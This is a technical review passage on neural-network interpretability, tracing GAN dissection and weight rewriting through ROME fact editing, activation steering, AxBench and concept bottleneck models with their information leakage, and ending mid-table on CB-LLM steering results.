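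They first applied a version of network dissection, using another network to outline the objects in each generated picture. One layer of a living-room generator had 65 units, out of 512, that matched sofas. A match of this kind doesn't show that a unit causes sofas to appear, so they then forced sets of units to zero, or to a fixed value typical of the object. For a set of units $U$ and an object type $c$, they defined the average causal effect as

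$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)],$$

where $s_c$ measures how much of the picture the object covers, $x_i$ is the picture with the units switched on, and $x_a$ is the same picture with them off. Objects tended to depend on several units, so an optimisation procedure searched for the sets with the greatest effect.

Switching off 20 of the generator's units removed most of the people, curtains and windows from its images of conference rooms. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned to treat some objects as optional and others as part of what defines the scene.

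Adding objects depended even more on the surroundings. Activating the same 20 "door" units added a door of suitable size and style to a building, but added nothing to the sky or a tree. Later layers evidently suppressed the change where a door made no sense. An intervention at one layer therefore has no fixed effect, and researchers met the same difficulty when they began to steer language models.

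People could also use the method to pick out, in about ten minutes, 20 units that were active in pictures with obvious flaws. Switching these off reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17.

### From editing pictures to editing facts

Forcing a unit's value changes the output only while the value is held. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, changed the weights instead, so that every later picture would follow a new rule. In their demonstration, a user copies a rider's helmet, pastes it onto a horse's head in one generated picture, and marks the heads of a few other horses. After about eight seconds of computing, the generator puts hats on horses in new pictures too.

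The method treats the weights of one layer as a memory. The weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $k$, the key, into an output vector $v$, the value. In the example, the key stands for the top of a horse's head and the new value for a hat. To store a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$ while disturbing the existing pairs as little as possible, one minimises $\|V - WK\|^2$ subject to $Wk_* = v_*$, where the columns of $K$ and $V$ are the existing keys and values. The solution is

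$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}.$$

The vector $\Lambda$ depends on the difference between the old and new outputs for $k_*$, and $C$ summarises which directions the existing keys use most. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*$ is (1, 0), only the first column of $W$ changes, so an input such as (0, 1) gives the same output as before. In realistic cases, $C^{-1}$ turns the update away from directions that many other keys share. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) extended the method from generators to image classifiers.

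The following year, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the method to language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to find where a model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal, and in the second they added noise to the vectors for the tower's name, which usually made the answer wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single internal state to its value from the normal run, to see how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

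Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from the MLP layers, whose contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* then edited an MLP in the middle layers with rank-one model editing (ROME). The key is the MLP's average internal activation at the end of the subject's name. Optimisation finds a value that makes the model answer, say, "Paris", without much affecting how it completes "Space Needle is a". The update formula is the one from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, except that $\Lambda$ can be calculated directly in this kind of layer. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new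 answer 99.8% of the time.

The editing half of ROME clearly descends from this earlier work. Meng and colleagues credit "Rewriting a Deep Generative Model" (2020) for the idea of inserting a new key-value pair this way, and David Bau is an equal first author of the ROME paper. Bau, Jun-Yan Zhu and Antonio Torralba co-authored both the 2020 paper and GAN Dissection. For the tracing half, Meng and colleagues credit Jesse Vig and colleagues, who applied causal mediation analysis to language models in 2020. This statistical method finds the intermediate steps through which a cause acts.

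Meng and colleagues saw the successful edits as support for their account of where facts are stored. But they also conjectured that any fact could equally well be stored in any of the middle MLP layers. If so, an edit could work in a layer that had never held the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the tracing results were a poor guide to which layer was best to edit. ROME showed that researchers could change a chosen fact by editing one matrix, but didn't establish that the model had originally stored the fact there.

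### Steering vectors

Steering changes a language model's activations while it writes and leaves the weights alone. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a simple version called ActAdd. The researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts, one of which might be cheerful and the other gloomy, and records the activations $h_+$ and $h_-$ at the same layer. The difference between them is the steering vector. When the model processes a new prompt, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the input of that layer:

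$$h \leftarrow h + c\,(h_+ - h_-).$$

A larger $c$ makes the steering stronger. Later versions average the difference over many pairs of examples. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering usually needs less data than retraining and takes little computing. Researchers have used it to change how truthful a model is, how often it refuses requests and how positive it sounds.

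TCAV's sensitivity formula already contains $f(x) + \epsilon v_C$. TCAV measures the slope as $\epsilon$ approaches zero, while steering uses a large $\epsilon$ and runs the rest of the model on the result. Both get their direction from examples with and without a concept. These similarities might suggest that steering grew out of TCAV.

Later papers mostly trace steering and concept directions to work other than TCAV. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) traces steering to research on controlling generated text, beginning with a 2020 method that used a classifier to adjust a language model's activations. It then cites 2022 work on steering by Subramani and colleagues, which the ActAdd paper also cites. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reviews the idea that concepts are directions without mentioning TCAV. The earliest work it cites for the idea is on word vectors,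 which are lists of numbers representing words. The difference between two of these lists can stand for a relation such as gender. The TCAV paper also cites research on word vectors. The citations therefore fit a shared origin in that research better than direct descent from TCAV, although they can't rule out that TCAV influenced people who didn't mention it.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which the effects of steering vectors varied greatly between behaviours and were sometimes the opposite of what the researchers wanted. Even for a single behaviour, a vector that works on some inputs can fail or have the opposite effect on others.

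### AxBench and the 2026 reply

Sparse autoencoders provided another source of steering vectors. A researcher could pick a feature with a suitable label and push the model's activations along its direction without collecting examples. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare this method with other ways of controlling a model.

The concepts came from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features, with 500 for each of four sites (two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models). For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 training texts that included it, and the Gemma models generated 72 ordinary responses without it. In the detection test, each method had to distinguish new texts with the concept from texts without it. Some of the texts without the concept were deliberately difficult because they used a related word in a different sense.

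In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed it towards the concept. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

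| Method | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
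| Linear classifier (probe) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The detection figure is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, far above the autoencoder features chosen by label. For steering, subtracting one average from another worked better than the autoencoders, and asking the model for the concept worked better than any other method. With every steering method, stronger pushes also made the model worse at following instructions. Wu and colleagues accept that the autoencoders' weak results were partly due to poor labels, since the automatic system that wrote the labels tends to describe particular words rather than broader ideas.

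Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) pursued this explanation in *Steering LLMs?*. They used posts from eleven forums on the site Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each autoencoder feature, they found the tag that best matched the posts in which the feature was often active. They filtered out rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best pairs per forum. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA, which had scored about 0.6 on the same model in AxBench. Steering with the features still did worse than prompting.

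Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their title that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", but in the abstract they more modestly call the work a "partial rebuttal". AxBench sampled concepts and measured how well each method could produce them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched for features that matched some tag well and tested only those. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts, perhaps because the simpler labels were easier for the model to interpret. Still, the new labels account for some of the improvement in steering. When Jørgensen and Hansen sampled 100 features at random and kept the original labels, they got results much like AxBench's, but with the new feature-label pairs, steering mostly caught up with prompting in how well the output expressed the concept.

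Like network dissection, their procedure uses an overlap score to match features to human-supplied labels. They write that they know of no dedicated effort to label autoencoder features with supervised data, and they do not cite network dissection. They appear to have independently rediscovered this part of the older method.

### Detecting a concept and using it

In AxBench, the probe detected concepts as well as the difference between averages did, but steered less than half as well. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled texts raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 and didn't improve steering at all. An invented layer with two units shows one way this can happen. Unit 1 responds to stripes and to brightness, and unit 2 only to brightness:

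| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, dark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, bright | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Striped, dark | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Striped, bright | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The best way to detect stripes is to subtract unit 2 from unit 1, which cancels the brightness, so a classifier would learn the direction (1, −1). But stripes change only unit 1, so the average for striped pictures minus the average for plain ones is (1, 0). Pushing the activations along the classifier's direction would add stripes and also lower unit 2, which later layers would treat as a darker picture. Stefan Haufe and colleagues described this problem for brain imaging in 2014, and Jørgensen and Hansen cite them when they explain why an autoencoder's decoder represents a feature better than the encoder that detects it. AxBench did not test whether this problem limited the probe.

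The same layer can mislead TCAV. Suppose the network has a "night scene" class whose logit is minus the activation of unit 2. Stripes don't affect this logit. But a step along (1, −1) lowers unit 2 and raises the logit for every picture, so "striped" would get a perfect TCAV score for night scenes. Repeating the test with other random pictures wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake, because the classifier could keep finding the same direction.

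The examples can also contain more than the concept. When Kim and colleagues learned a vector from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes. The vector had probably picked up the executives' suits and ties.

A network may also carry information that it never uses. Barez and colleagues report that language researchers between 2016 and 2019 used probes to catalogue grammatical and other information in models' activations, and warn that the presence of such information alone supports only limited conclusions. Researchers have to change the activations along a direction to find out whether the model uses it.

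Adding a concept to a model does not fully test whether the model uses it. Steering strongly may move the activations to values that ordinary text would never produce, and the model's response there need not reflect how it normally works. GAN Dissection set a stricter standard, counting units as the cause of an object only if the object appears when they are on and disappears when they are off. AxBench tested only whether methods could add a concept, so even a direction with a high steering score might be one the model does not normally rely on.

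## How does a concept bottleneck work, and why did its concepts leak?

A direction that detects a concept in a trained network may not be one that the network uses. Concept bottleneck models avoid this problem by first predicting a list of concepts that people chose in advance, such as "striped" or "has hooves", and then computing the answer from that list alone.

Researchers had tried this in 2009 for recognising faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook those systems in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a method that works with almost any modern network. It resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and trains each unit to predict its concept. A user can then change one concept by overwriting its unit's value, whereas with TCAV and other post-hoc methods it is unclear how to change one concept in the activations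 without disturbing others.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

The model has two parts. The first, $g$, turns an input $x$ into concept values, and the second, $f$, turns those values into an answer, so the whole prediction is $f(g(x))$. Every training example needs the true concepts $c$ as well as the right answer $y$. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the parts, using $L_C$ to measure errors in the concepts and $L_Y$ to measure errors in the answer.

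Independent training fits each part separately, and $f$ learns from the true concepts:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i).$$

Sequential training fits $\hat g$ in the same way but then trains $f$ on the predicted concepts, $\hat g(x_i)$, so that $f$ can adapt to the mistakes of $\hat g$. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

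$$\sum_i \big[\, L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x_i), c_i) \,\big].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. As it approaches zero, the concept layer becomes an ordinary layer.

The models graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had recorded, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In a second task, they identified 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

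| Model | X-rays: error in the grade (root mean square) | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The joint model was slightly better than the standard network on x-rays and slightly worse on birds. Koh and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to predict the concepts without having to base its answer on them. Its error was 0.425 on x-rays and 16.2% on birds, so the bottleneck's small lead on x-rays probably came largely from the extra labels. Still, these were good results for a method with a reputation for sacrificing accuracy. The bottlenecks got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for probes on the standard network. When each species appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind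 in testing, the joint model's error rose to 48.2% and the standard network's to 62.7%.

### Correcting concepts at test time

The main attraction was that a person could correct the model. A radiologist who saw that a supposed bone spur was a flaw in the image could change the bone spur value, and $f$ would recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

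The training method greatly affected how much corrections helped. Without corrections, the independent x-ray model was slightly worse than the other two, but it was the best once all ten concepts were correct, because its $f$ had learned from true values. A joint model with a very low $\lambda$ became slightly worse when it received the true concepts. On birds, corrections helped the independent and sequential models but not the joint one, which had come closest to the standard network's accuracy. A variant of the joint model that passed probabilities to $f$ instead of logits responded better to corrections, but its error was 22.4%.

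The bird results also depend on how Koh and colleagues cleaned the data. The original attribute labels were noisy, so for each attribute they gave every bird the majority label for its species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow received that label. They acknowledge that this makes the correction results optimistic, since real birds of one species differ and real experts make mistakes.

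The vote also ties the concepts closely to the answer. Every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, so a complete list of true attributes practically identifies the species, and each correction narrows down the species as well as describing the bird. Even photographs that don't show the belly have a label for its colour. Koh and colleagues avoided correcting attributes that were out of sight, but the model still had to learn them, and one way to predict the colour of a hidden belly is to recognise the species first. The x-rays don't have this problem, because two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels.

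### How a concept leaks

Most bottlenecks pass on soft concepts, which are probabilities or similar graded scores, while a hard concept is simply yes or no. A soft value can carry more than its name says. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate this with a model that must tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the concepts are useless for the task. But suppose the first part of the model learned to give these values:

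| Photograph | "Fur" | "Tail" | "Fur" minus "tail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Dog | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.10 |

In both cases, a person reading the values would conclude that the animal probably has fur and a tail. But the second part of the model can multiply the last column by 50 and use the result as the logit for "cat", which gives the right answer a probability of 99.3% for each photograph.

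Joint training favours this solution. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the truth. With both concepts at 0.6 for every animal, their total error would be 1.022. The values in the table raise this slightly, to 1.029, but reduce the error in the answer from 0.693, the result of guessing, to 0.007.

Correcting the concepts can then make the prediction worse. Someone who sees that the dog has fur changes 0.55 to 1. The difference becomes 0.35, and the model now classifies the dog as a cat with near certainty. If the person also sets "tail" to 1, the difference is zero and gives the model no basis for choosing between dog and cat. Both corrections were accurate, but they erased the information the model had been using.

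*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the answer $y$ that the soft concepts $\hat c$ add to the hard ones $c$:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the hard concepts leave one bit of uncertainty and the soft ones leave none, so the model leaks one bit, which is the entire answer.

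### The evidence from 2021

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by reducing the x-ray bottleneck to a single concept. They compared each model with one that received the concept's true value. A model that passes on only that concept should not do much better than one given the true value. But the jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, while the models given true values had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, so the single number evidently carried much of the network's information about the knee. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only safe way to train these models.

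Margeloiu and colleagues also made heat maps of the pixels that influenced each bird attribute. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. A model that first identifies the species and then predicts the attributes from the species would be expected to produce such maps, and the uniform labels would encourage this approach. But heat maps are weak evidence, for the reasons Rudin gave, and Margeloiu and colleagues accept that the available methods may be unsuited to bottlenecks.

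Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that concepts can leak even without joint training, which had seemed a natural cause because it rewards the first part of the model for helping with the answer. They took handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network to predict the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right answer was always no. After that, they trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using the two probabilities. The second network would have been right half the time if the probabilities had carried no information about the other digits, but it was right 69% of the time.

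The concepts leaked because a concept's probability depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no. A digit that looks slightly like a 4 scores a little higher than one that looks nothing like a 4, so the probabilities record roughly where each digit lies among all the others, which gives some information about which digit it is. Concepts defined by random, meaningless boundaries leaked in the same way, and more of them leaked more information.

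In an artificial task that depended on three concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues named only two. A network given the true values of those two scored 0.875, where 1 is perfect ranking. A joint bottleneck with the same two concepts scored 0.999, so its concept units must also have carried information about the third. Neither of the two other precautions the researchers tried stopped the leakage. When they added a spare, unnamed unit for the missing concept, the named units still carried information beyond their own concepts, and the spare unit often failed to capture the missing one. Concept whitening, a method from Rudin's group that removes correlations between concept units, also failed, since two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry a lot of information about each other.

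### What the remedies cost

The obvious fix is to round the concepts to yes or no. In the cat and dog example, every value becomes 1 and the difference disappears. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Accuracy stayed high with soft concepts but fell to about 0.5 with hard ones, as it should when the concepts are irrelevant. Hard concepts can still leak, however. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can reveal a good deal about simple images such as digits.

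The price is accuracy, and Havasi and colleagues identify two reasons for the loss. The concept list may omit something that the answer depends on. Also, a model that predicts each concept separately can't express the fact that some combinations, such as fur and scales, do not occur. For the second problem they built an autoregressive predictor, which takes account of the concepts it has already predicted when it predicts the next. They compared it with earlier designs on the birds:

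| Model | All 112 attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

In 2020, Koh and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ as in the first row and reported that the joint model got 3.1% of attributes wrong. With 112 attributes, that is three or four mistakes per photograph, and the first row shows that Havasi and colleagues found almost no photographs without one. The autoregressive model scores far higher, but the two figures in its row are nearly equal, probably because a fully correct list of species-wide attributes amounts to naming the species. Its gain was much smaller on Havasi and colleagues' other dataset, of hospital records, where it predicted every concept correctly 41.0% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the plain hard model.

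To make up for missing concepts, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel, a set of extra, unnamed yes-or-no values that the model learns for itself. Later bottlenecks for language models also use side channels. When they trained on only some of the named concepts, the side channel raised the hard model's accuracy to that of the soft joint model. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel might duplicate a named concept and so weaken corrections. In these tests, corrections worked about as well as in a model with the full list of concepts, except on birds when the model had only one or two groups of attributes.

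With the side channel, part of the explanation consists of values that nobody can name. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* makes this visible with a completeness score, which measures the share of the available information about the answer that the named concepts contain, and with the option of predicting without the side channel. Training the bird model also took nearly five hours instead of about 53 minutes. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and correction, but Havasi and colleagues' results don't support the claim about correction.

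Concept embeddings, introduced in 2022, instead let each concept carry more information. For every concept, the model computes two lists of numbers from the image, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent, and blends them according to the concept's probability. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) explains why corrections still work. A correction swaps one list for the other, and since both come from the image, the leaked information survives. Training also includes random corrections, so the model learns to handle them. Embeddings can thus be both accurate and correctable. But a list labelled "fur" may contain almost anything about the animal, so a person learns less from the label about what the model is using.

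### Was there ever a bottleneck?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The objective rewards each value for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for carrying other information. In principle, one value could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

Researchers withheld some attributes from training and measured how much the model's internal values reduced uncertainty about them, beyond what the named concepts already revealed. For birds, the reduction was 3.8% in both a standard bottleneck and an ordinary network. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it was 18.5% in the bottleneck and 19.8% in the ordinary network. The bottleneck therefore kept out very little extra information on these two datasets. It kept out more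 on a set of artificial scenes, where the reduction was 18.1% against 45.5%, so a bottleneck can sometimes limit leakage. Concept embeddings retained more extra information than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, with a reduction of 27.2%.

Almudévar and colleagues add the missing penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, the target value is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and training penalises the squared distance from that target. Giving cats and dogs different values for "fur" would therefore be penalised. At the strictest setting, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5% on birds. On the artificial scenes, where the named concepts carried little information about the answer, it fell from 100% to 30.1%. They do not count these drops as a loss, because the model had been getting those answers from information that its concepts did not name.

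Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite conclusion from the same predicament. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will usually be too inaccurate for anyone to want. The position paper therefore defends "benign" leakage, which supplies what the concepts lack while keeping the information about each concept in a known place where a correction can reach it. To encourage this, training adds a second error term,

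$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(f(g(x \mid C := c)), y)\big],$$

which is the error in the answer after someone has corrected every concept. If the model is to do well on this term, it has to use the true concepts when it gets them and find the remaining information elsewhere.

The main test used only 22 of the bird attributes and added 500 unnamed units. This model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck with the same 22 attributes. It predicted the attributes about as well as the independent bottleneck, and corrections improved its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five units with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five, about as many as two independent models that start from different random weights. Without the extra term, they shared only 2.01.

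These results counter the claim that leakage necessarily ruins corrections, but they are less convincing on interpretability. The comparison covers five units, and the other 517 could easily outweigh them in total. Some of those must matter, since the model was far more accurate than its named concepts alone allowed. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But such a model computes its answers from the named concepts and nothing else, so the list does account for its predictions, even though it doesn't fully describe the bird. The paper also sets aside the worry that leaked information includes misleading shortcuts, on the grounds that all neural networks have this problem. Yet a large part of the case for bottlenecks was that they would avoid some of the problems of ordinary networks.

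### Concepts without hand labels

Few datasets come with concept labels such as radiologists' notes or attributes for every bird. In 2023 two designs removed most of the need for such labels by borrowing methods from post-hoc interpretation. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. Post-hoc bottlenecks leave a trained network unchanged and build a concept layer from TCAV's concept activation vectors. The user supplies example pictures of each concept, perhaps from network dissection's Broden dataset, or just the concept's name if the network is CLIP. Label-free bottlenecks get their list of concepts from a language model and use CLIP-Dissect to connect the concepts to the network. Despite its name, a post-hoc bottleneck is interpretable by design in the sense used here, because its final answer is computed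 from the concept scores.

Language models do not always propose sensible concepts. For photographs of skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that they had proposed concepts such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report". Such a concept can still raise accuracy, because its score is a mixture of the network's activations, and the final classifier can use that mixture regardless of the concept's name.

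Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested an extreme case by replacing the concepts with random mixtures of activations. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, these did nearly as well as the same number of real concepts. Mixtures can work because they can preserve the information in the activations, even though the mixtures themselves may mean nothing to a person. For example, given the mixtures $a + b$ and $a - b$ of two activations, half their sum is $a$ and half their difference is $b$, so a classifier that receives both mixtures can recover both activations. Real networks have many more activations, but these vary in relatively few independent ways, so a moderate number of mixtures is often enough.

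High accuracy on the final task is therefore no evidence that a concept layer detects its concepts. To test this, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial pictures of coloured, patterned shapes, for which they knew every concept. They trained one bottleneck's concepts on pictures in a very different style. Its concept predictions were 98% accurate on those pictures and 77% accurate on the shapes, yet the classifier on top of them identified every shape correctly. When they replaced this classifier with the correct rule for working out the answer from the concepts, accuracy dropped to 21%, which shows that the trained classifier had learned to compensate for wrong concept predictions.

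Another bottleneck, whose labels came from an automatic object detector, fell from 100% to 4% in the same test, close to the 3% expected from guessing. The test may have been unfair, because the detector had been trained on natural photographs. By contrast, when Schmalwasser and colleagues flipped a quarter of the true labels at random, the model still learned concepts that were 98% accurate, because the mistakes cancelled out. The models that now label concepts automatically make systematic mistakes, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, and these do not cancel out.

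### Concepts from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders became popular for studying language models, and image researchers have started to use them to choose a bottleneck's concepts. An earlier design, from 2024, used the autoencoder's features directly as the concept layer, but it worked only with CLIP. De Santis and colleagues train an autoencoder on any image network and show GPT-4.1 the pictures that most activate each feature, next to pictures that do not activate it. GPT-4.1 proposes a name for the feature, then marks up to 1,000 pictures for whether they contain the named concept. The researchers train a new concept layer on those marks instead of using the features themselves, because a name is only a hypothesis about what a feature responds to. Naming and marking cost about 16 cents per concept, or a little over 400 dollars for the 2,648 concepts in their largest model.

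To limit leakage, they also restrict how many concepts a decision can draw on. In the strictest comparison, an average of five concepts had to make up 95% of the total contribution to a class's score. Under that limit, their model correctly classified 72.2% of images in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object. The label-free design scored 62.2%, and the original network 76.2%. On birds, the three models scored 73.7%, 58.1% and 76.7%. Concepts that a network has already learned are evidently easier to predict from its activations than concepts that a language model suggests without access to those activations.

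De Santis and colleagues then repeated the bird experiment with random words as the concepts. One rival design still matched the original network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per decision. Its labelling system was applied for each concept only to pictures of the classes that concept was supposed to describe, so learning the concept was almost the same as learning the class. The majority vote of 2020 had created a similar shortcut by giving every bird of a species the same attributes.

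When the rival design's labelling system checked pictures of every class for each concept, the shortcut disappeared. In the design based on sparse autoencoders, the real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words when each decision used three to five concepts, but about the same accuracy with ten or more. De Santis and colleagues conclude that their limit reduces leakage without eliminating it. They also point out that the step from picture to concept is still a black box in every design of this kind, so a bottleneck can show that a diagnosis depended on "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" but not which features of the photograph led the network to detect them.

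## Can a language model be built around named concepts?

Concept bottleneck models for images can use short lists of concepts because their tasks are narrow. Ten concepts cover most of what a radiologist looks for in an arthritic knee, and 112 attributes are enough to distinguish 200 bird species. A language model may have to continue a contract, a recipe or a mathematical proof, and no short list covers all three. Even with a long list, someone would have to label where each concept occurs in the training text, which can run to a trillion tokens or more.

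Image researchers had already faced a milder form of this problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes designs that added unnamed concepts to the bottleneck, on the theory that having too few named concepts forces extra information into them. Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, Julius Adebayo and colleagues took the same approach in 2024 with concept bottleneck generative models, which produce images instead of classifying them. These models compute each image from a set of known concepts and a second, unnamed set. A training penalty pushes the two sets towards right angles to each other, so that they don't carry the same information.

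Language models built around named concepts also need an unnamed channel, and they can easily come to rely on it instead of the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that such a channel can carry information about the named concepts as well as about the answer. If it carries both, the model barely needs the named concepts to produce the answer.

### CB-LLM

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) turned existing language models into bottleneck models called CB-LLMs. They built one version to classify texts and another to write them, and presented both at the ICLR conference in 2025.

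For the classifier, ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. A small model converts each concept and each text into a list of numbers, and a concept's score for a text is the similarity of their lists. This scoring took about 1.6 hours on the largest datasets. Earlier text bottlenecks had asked a large language model about every pair of text and concept, which would have required 267 million queries for one of these datasets.

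A correction step then sets to zero all negative scores and the scores of any concept that ChatGPT proposed for a different class. The network learns to reproduce the corrected scores, and a sparse linear layer computes the class from them. Accuracy on four datasets was between 94.1% and 99.3%. It was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned network's accuracy on every dataset, and slightly higher on two.

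Without the correction, accuracy was one to five points lower. But the correction uses each review's correct class to set its concept labels. "Overpriced" belongs to the negative class, so a favourable review that criticises the prices is labelled zero for that concept. The network therefore learns the class along with the concept, much as happened when the majority vote of 2020 gave every bird of a species the same attributes.

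Crowd workers looked at the texts that most activated each concept unit and rated how well they matched its name. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, against 2.75 for a bottleneck that used a language model's labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset. Because the workers saw only the strongest activations, their ratings would not reveal the favourable reviews that the "overpriced" unit misses. Sun and colleagues got better evidence that this unit matches its name by deleting it. This changed the prediction for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews did describe something as overpriced.

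The second version, which writes text, adds two layers side by side to Meta's Llama 3 8B. One layer has a unit for each named concept, the other has unnamed units, and the final weights compute the logits from both. To keep the unnamed units from carrying information about the concept, the researchers trained a linear classifier to guess the concept from them. At the same time, they trained the unnamed units to make the classifier rate every concept equally likely. If this adversarial training works, information about the concept has to pass through the named units.

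The concepts in these experiments were just the classes of the datasets, such as world, sport, business and technology for news. In the steering test, the researchers set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write 100 tokens without a prompt, and had a classifier check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The figures are success rates:

| Dataset | Concepts | Chance | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
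|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| AG News | 4 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
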